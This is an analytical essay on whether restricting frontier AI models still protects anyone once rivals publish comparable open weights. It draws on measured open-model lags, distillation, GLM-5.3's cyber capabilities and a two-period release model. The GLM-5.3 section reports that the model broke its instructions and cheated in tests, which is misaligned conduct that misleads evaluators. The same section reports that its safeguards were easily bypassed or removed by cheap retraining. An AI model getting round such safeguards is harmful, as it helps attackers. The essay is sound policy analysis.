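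The choice between open and closed can be considered at four scopes, and releasing a weaker model matters at one of them, a developer's whole range of models. At that scope, it is a real alternative to publishing everything or nothing. It also gives both sides something, provided that the published model isn't capable enough to help an attacker do serious harm. OpenAI tested gpt-oss to try to show that it was below that level. Without such a test, we know only that the published model is weaker than the company's best.

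Whether a weaker open model is an adequate substitute depends on why someone wanted the stronger one. A clinic that needs to summarise its records offline probably doesn't care whether its model is at the frontier. A researcher who studies how the strongest models behave cares very much, because a weaker model may behave differently. Start-ups that compete with the developer also have reason to care, since they would be building on a model the developer had already surpassed.

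Removing dangerous abilities would satisfy more of these people than reducing the model's overall quality, but it would disappoint security teams. They want a capable model on their own machines because it can find flaws and analyse attacks, and those are among the abilities a cautious developer would remove. To use the complete version, they would have to apply for access to it on the developer's computers and send their evidence there.

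## How long restricted access lasts when rivals publish weights

A developer that keeps its most capable model behind an API restricts only its own model. If another company publishes the weights of a model that can do the same work, anyone the developer turned away can download that one instead. Some people conclude that nobody can prevent such capabilities from spreading, and that tiered access, staged releases and weaker open versions only delay it.

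### The collapse argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Restricting a model keeps a dangerous ability from attackers only until they can download a comparable model.
2. Other developers publish comparable models within months.
3. Every restriction therefore stops protecting people within months.
4. So the real choice is between making the ability public now and making it public soon.

Uren (2026) made a similar argument in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just issued a joint warning about AI and cyber threats. Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could reserve such capabilities for people with good intentions. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wants the discussion to move beyond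 denying attackers access to frontier models.

If they are right, the middle options won't last. Much depends on premise 2, a forecast about what other companies will do. The best evidence for it is how quickly those companies have published weights so far.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka measures how far major open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index designed for comparing models over time. The lag is the number of days between the first day a closed model with an equal or higher score was publicly available and the day the open model's weights were released. It was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026. These models date from 2024 to 2026, and their lags show no steady trend.

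A short lag at launch doesn't mean that every closed model loses its lead that quickly. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) makes the same kind of calculation and points out that it measures how long ago a closed model reached the same capability, not how far open models are behind the current frontier. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a similar index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

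According to Raschka's dates, Fable 5 kept its lead over the open-weight models just listed for 148 days, from its release on 9 June until Kimi K3.1 Pro beat its score on 4 November. Its successor, Fable 5.1, kept its lead for only 64 days.

The average lag on Epoch AI's own index grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening.

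Mozilla instead estimates a lead of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The evaluation group METR times how long tasks take human experts and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, this length has doubled about every 5.5 months. A 4.4-month lead is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as open models can. Mozilla also finds that open models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months, but Epoch finds that the gap has widened slightly, which is a reason not to count on that.

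The lag in cyber capability matters more to the collapse argument than the general lag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as a model released almost seven months before it.

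AISI therefore puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls in them lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI made little effort to improve the open models' performance, so its results may slightly understate what they can do.

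Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure in October for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch therefore finds a longer lag in cyber than in general ability. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found the reverse for GLM-5.2, with a lag of six months overall but four in cyber. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, reports four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not.

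Most of these figures compare publicly available models, so they don't account for the time between a model's development and its release. As Raschka notes, a laboratory may have reached a score months before it put a model on sale. Its lead over open weights, and the time it had to help defenders, would then be longer than the figures suggest. But a rival also has its model before it publishes the weights. For someone who mainly fears the government of that rival's country, the date that matters is when the rival first had the model, which outsiders don't know.

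Premise 2 is roughly right, then, if "months" means anything from two to ten.

### Distillation

The lag is short partly because a follower can learn from the leader's product. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only API access to the stronger model, so it can copy some of a closed-weight model's ability without obtaining the weights.

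Distillation is not in itself illegal, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. On 8 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

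People disagree about how much distillation explains the short lag. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

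There is some evidence for each view. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of having distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. GLM-5.2 came out only 54 days after GPT-5.5, so the copying would have been quick. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise finding software flaws in controlled environments. That kind of training doesn't need answers from another company's model. Z.ai also couldn't easily have distilled Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that GLM-5.3 most resembles in hacking, because Anthropic never put it on general sale.

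The answer affects how long restrictions can last. If Chinese developers keep up mainly through distillation, providers could lengthen the lag by catching distillers. Checking customers' identities, as the cybersecurity programmes do, would help. If Chinese developers mostly make their own progress, catching distillers would lengthen the lag only slightly. To shorten the lag for American developers, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the leading closed laboratories consider selling them the right to distil.

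### The two-period example with a rival

Waiting looked best when one developer chose between publishing a possibly dangerous model now, publishing it after a test, and never publishing it. That changes if a rival is certain to publish an equally dangerous model at the start of the second period, because there is then a 10% chance of a harm of 120 whatever the developer does. The score for publishing now stays at 8, since it already includes the expected loss of 12. The scores for the other two policies each fall by 12.

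| Policy | No rival | Rival's model is dangerous exactly when this one is | Rival's model has its own separate 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 8 | 8 | −4 |
| Restrict, test, publish if safe | 13.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Never publish | 8 | −4 | −4 |

The middle column illustrates the collapse argument with numbers. If the harm will happen anyway, restricting the model gives up the benefits of open weights without preventing that harm.

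That column assumes, among other things, that the two models share the same danger and that the rival is certain to publish. If each model has its own 10% risk and the harms add up, the rival lowers the value of every policy by 12 and waiting is best again, as the last column shows. If the chance that the rival publishes is *q*, waiting is worth 13.4 − 12*q*, which is more than 8 when *q* is below 45%.

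The calculation also leaves out any benefit to the public from the rival's weights. If those weights are as useful as the developer's own, the values of waiting and of never publishing both rise to 2, still well below 8.

Finally, this assumes the harm is the same size whether it comes now or six months later. If defenders can use those months to reduce it from 120 to below 54, waiting is better than publishing now, even when the rival is certain to publish. GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of how much defenders can do in a few months.

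### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, gave selected security partners access first, and published the weights about two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration requirements of OpenAI and Anthropic. The model has 320 billion weights, about a tenth as many as the largest open models, and a permissive licence.

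On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete working attacks by itself. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures. GLM-5.3 exploited known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

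These results support the collapse argument. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and a model of roughly its strength was available to download less than five months later. In May, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Judging by his company's later tests, that estimate was slightly too long.

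The difference of 6 in 410 could easily be chance. Anthropic interprets the jump from zero to four on the harder tasks as the crossing of a threshold, but a model that succeeds 2% of the time would score zero on 100 tasks in about one test out of eight. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in separate tests by the security company Irregular, the model carried out some multistage attacks but also broke its instructions and cheated. Such cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, although a criminal may not care how it gets the answer.

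Fasano and colleagues also criticise Z.ai for releasing the model without meaningful safeguards. Simple tricks bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. This criticism partly applies to open weights in general, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Vonk estimates that retraining GLM-5.3 this way costs about $1,200.

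Once one person removes an open-weight model's safeguards and publishes the result, others don't have to repeat the work. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, jyn (2026) found that about a week after the release of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, a group called DeAlignAI had posted a version online with its refusals removed. It runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. Better safeguards would therefore have slowed the first person to remove them more than the people who used the modified version afterward.

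Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells the restricted alternative, so it has an interest in reaching alarming conclusions. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, is the critic who has engaged most openly with the evidence. In early autumn he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of what was already happening. When he wrote this, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed.

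Then a rush of disclosures, which some called "Black October", revealed critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. Lambert's main reason for calm is that an attacker who finds a flaw must still complete several steps before doing any harm.

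It is hard to tell from the news who is right. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list incidents from the autumn, including a loss of $6.34 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and several stolen sets of passwords and keys. Such a list can't show whether the attackers used GLM-5.3, some other model or none, and some of the incidents were failed upgrades rather than attacks. A rush of disclosed flaws is ambiguous too, because defenders also disclose flaws and may be working faster.

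### What defenders can do with a few months

Anthropic's Glasswing programme was meant to use the lag before rivals publish weights. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, over two months before GLM-5.3's weights were public, and Fasano and colleagues describe this as a head start. The programme is the best evidence that a temporary restriction can do lasting good, since a repaired flaw stays repaired after attackers catch up.

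Finding ten thousand flaws does not fix them on users' machines, however. Developers of open-source software usually publish a repair before it reaches users in an update, and an attacker can study the repair to work out the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. For six recent releases, GLM-5.3 turned published repairs into working attacks before the update came out, for roughly $1,000 each. Once a user visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer.

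Defenders who publish repairs for thousands of flaws therefore also give attackers thousands of clues. A restriction is worthwhile only if it lasts until users have installed the updates, and some never will. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Software companies can shorten the delay between publishing a repair and shipping it, and Ament and colleagues have given them a strong reason to.

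The lack of an obvious disaster in September doesn't show how much the head start helped. Perhaps Glasswing's partners had fixed the flaws that mattered most, or perhaps the danger was never as great as Anthropic feared, and outsiders would have seen much the same result either way.

Even so, the last step of the collapse argument doesn't follow. Each restriction may expire after a few months, but developers can keep restricting their newest models. A newspaper that makes its articles free after a week still gives subscribers a permanent one-week lead. Similarly, if the lag stays near five months, vetted defenders will always have a model about five months ahead of anything attackers can download.

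That lead is useful only if defenders can act before it ends. They often can with software but not with a pandemic, so the collapse argument is much stronger for biological weapons. Once a comparable model is public, a provider also has less reason to keep refusing people at that level of capability, because the defenders it turns away lose a tool that attackers already have.

### Equal scores and equal danger

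The collapse argument also assumes that a rival's model is about as dangerous as the restricted one, but the measurements compare test scores. A rival's model could match the average score across many tests and still be weak in the one skill an attacker needs. AISI also cautioned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

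How long restricting access helps also depends on who the user is. The newsletter post *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that Mythos is much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 when an amateur uses it, but that the difference would probably be much smaller for a state that employs hundreds of experts. If so, once a rival publishes a model's weights, restricting a more capable model may no longer protect against states but can still keep some dangerous capabilities from amateurs.

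An open-weight model may be more dangerous than a higher-scoring hosted one, because nobody filters its users' requests or closes their accounts. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. An attacker would still have found GLM-5.3 more useful if the other two models' filters blocked the work.

### Rules for every developer

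Premise 2 describes companies' choices, which governments could try to change. AI Frontiers reports that some researchers want an enforced gap between closed and open releases, and that members of Congress have repeatedly proposed allowing open release only for low-risk frontier models. The essay argues against both.

A rule in one country would also do little to change how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. The best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. If the United States had banned all its own open-weight models, the leading open-weight model on 3 December would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier.

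Hedlin opposes a US ban for this reason and hopes for safety standards that bind both the US and China. Hedlin argues that if the US proposed such standards without strong open models of its own, it might appear to be using safety as a pretext to hold back a competitor. Hedlin therefore wants the federal government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. This might make an agreement easier to reach, but until then it would add to the supply of capable open weights. China may also have its own reasons to act. Its draft export controls would restrict technology for using AI to find software flaws, and Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find them.

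In the two-period example, developers that care about the total result would have a good chance of keeping an agreement to wait. If the rival is going to publish, publishing now scores 8 and waiting scores 1.4. If the rival also waits and tests, waiting scores 13.4 and publishing still scores 8. Each developer would therefore prefer to wait if it were sure the other would too. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, which is easier to solve than one in which each side gains by cheating. Real companies, however, also want customers and prestige, which may make it profitable to publish first.

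The more developers there are, the harder it is to be sure that none will publish weights. If five rivals act independently and are equally likely to publish, each must be less than about 11% likely to do so to keep the chance of at least one release below 45%. Publishing weights is a public act, so a developer couldn't secretly break an agreement to withhold them, but nobody could undo the release.
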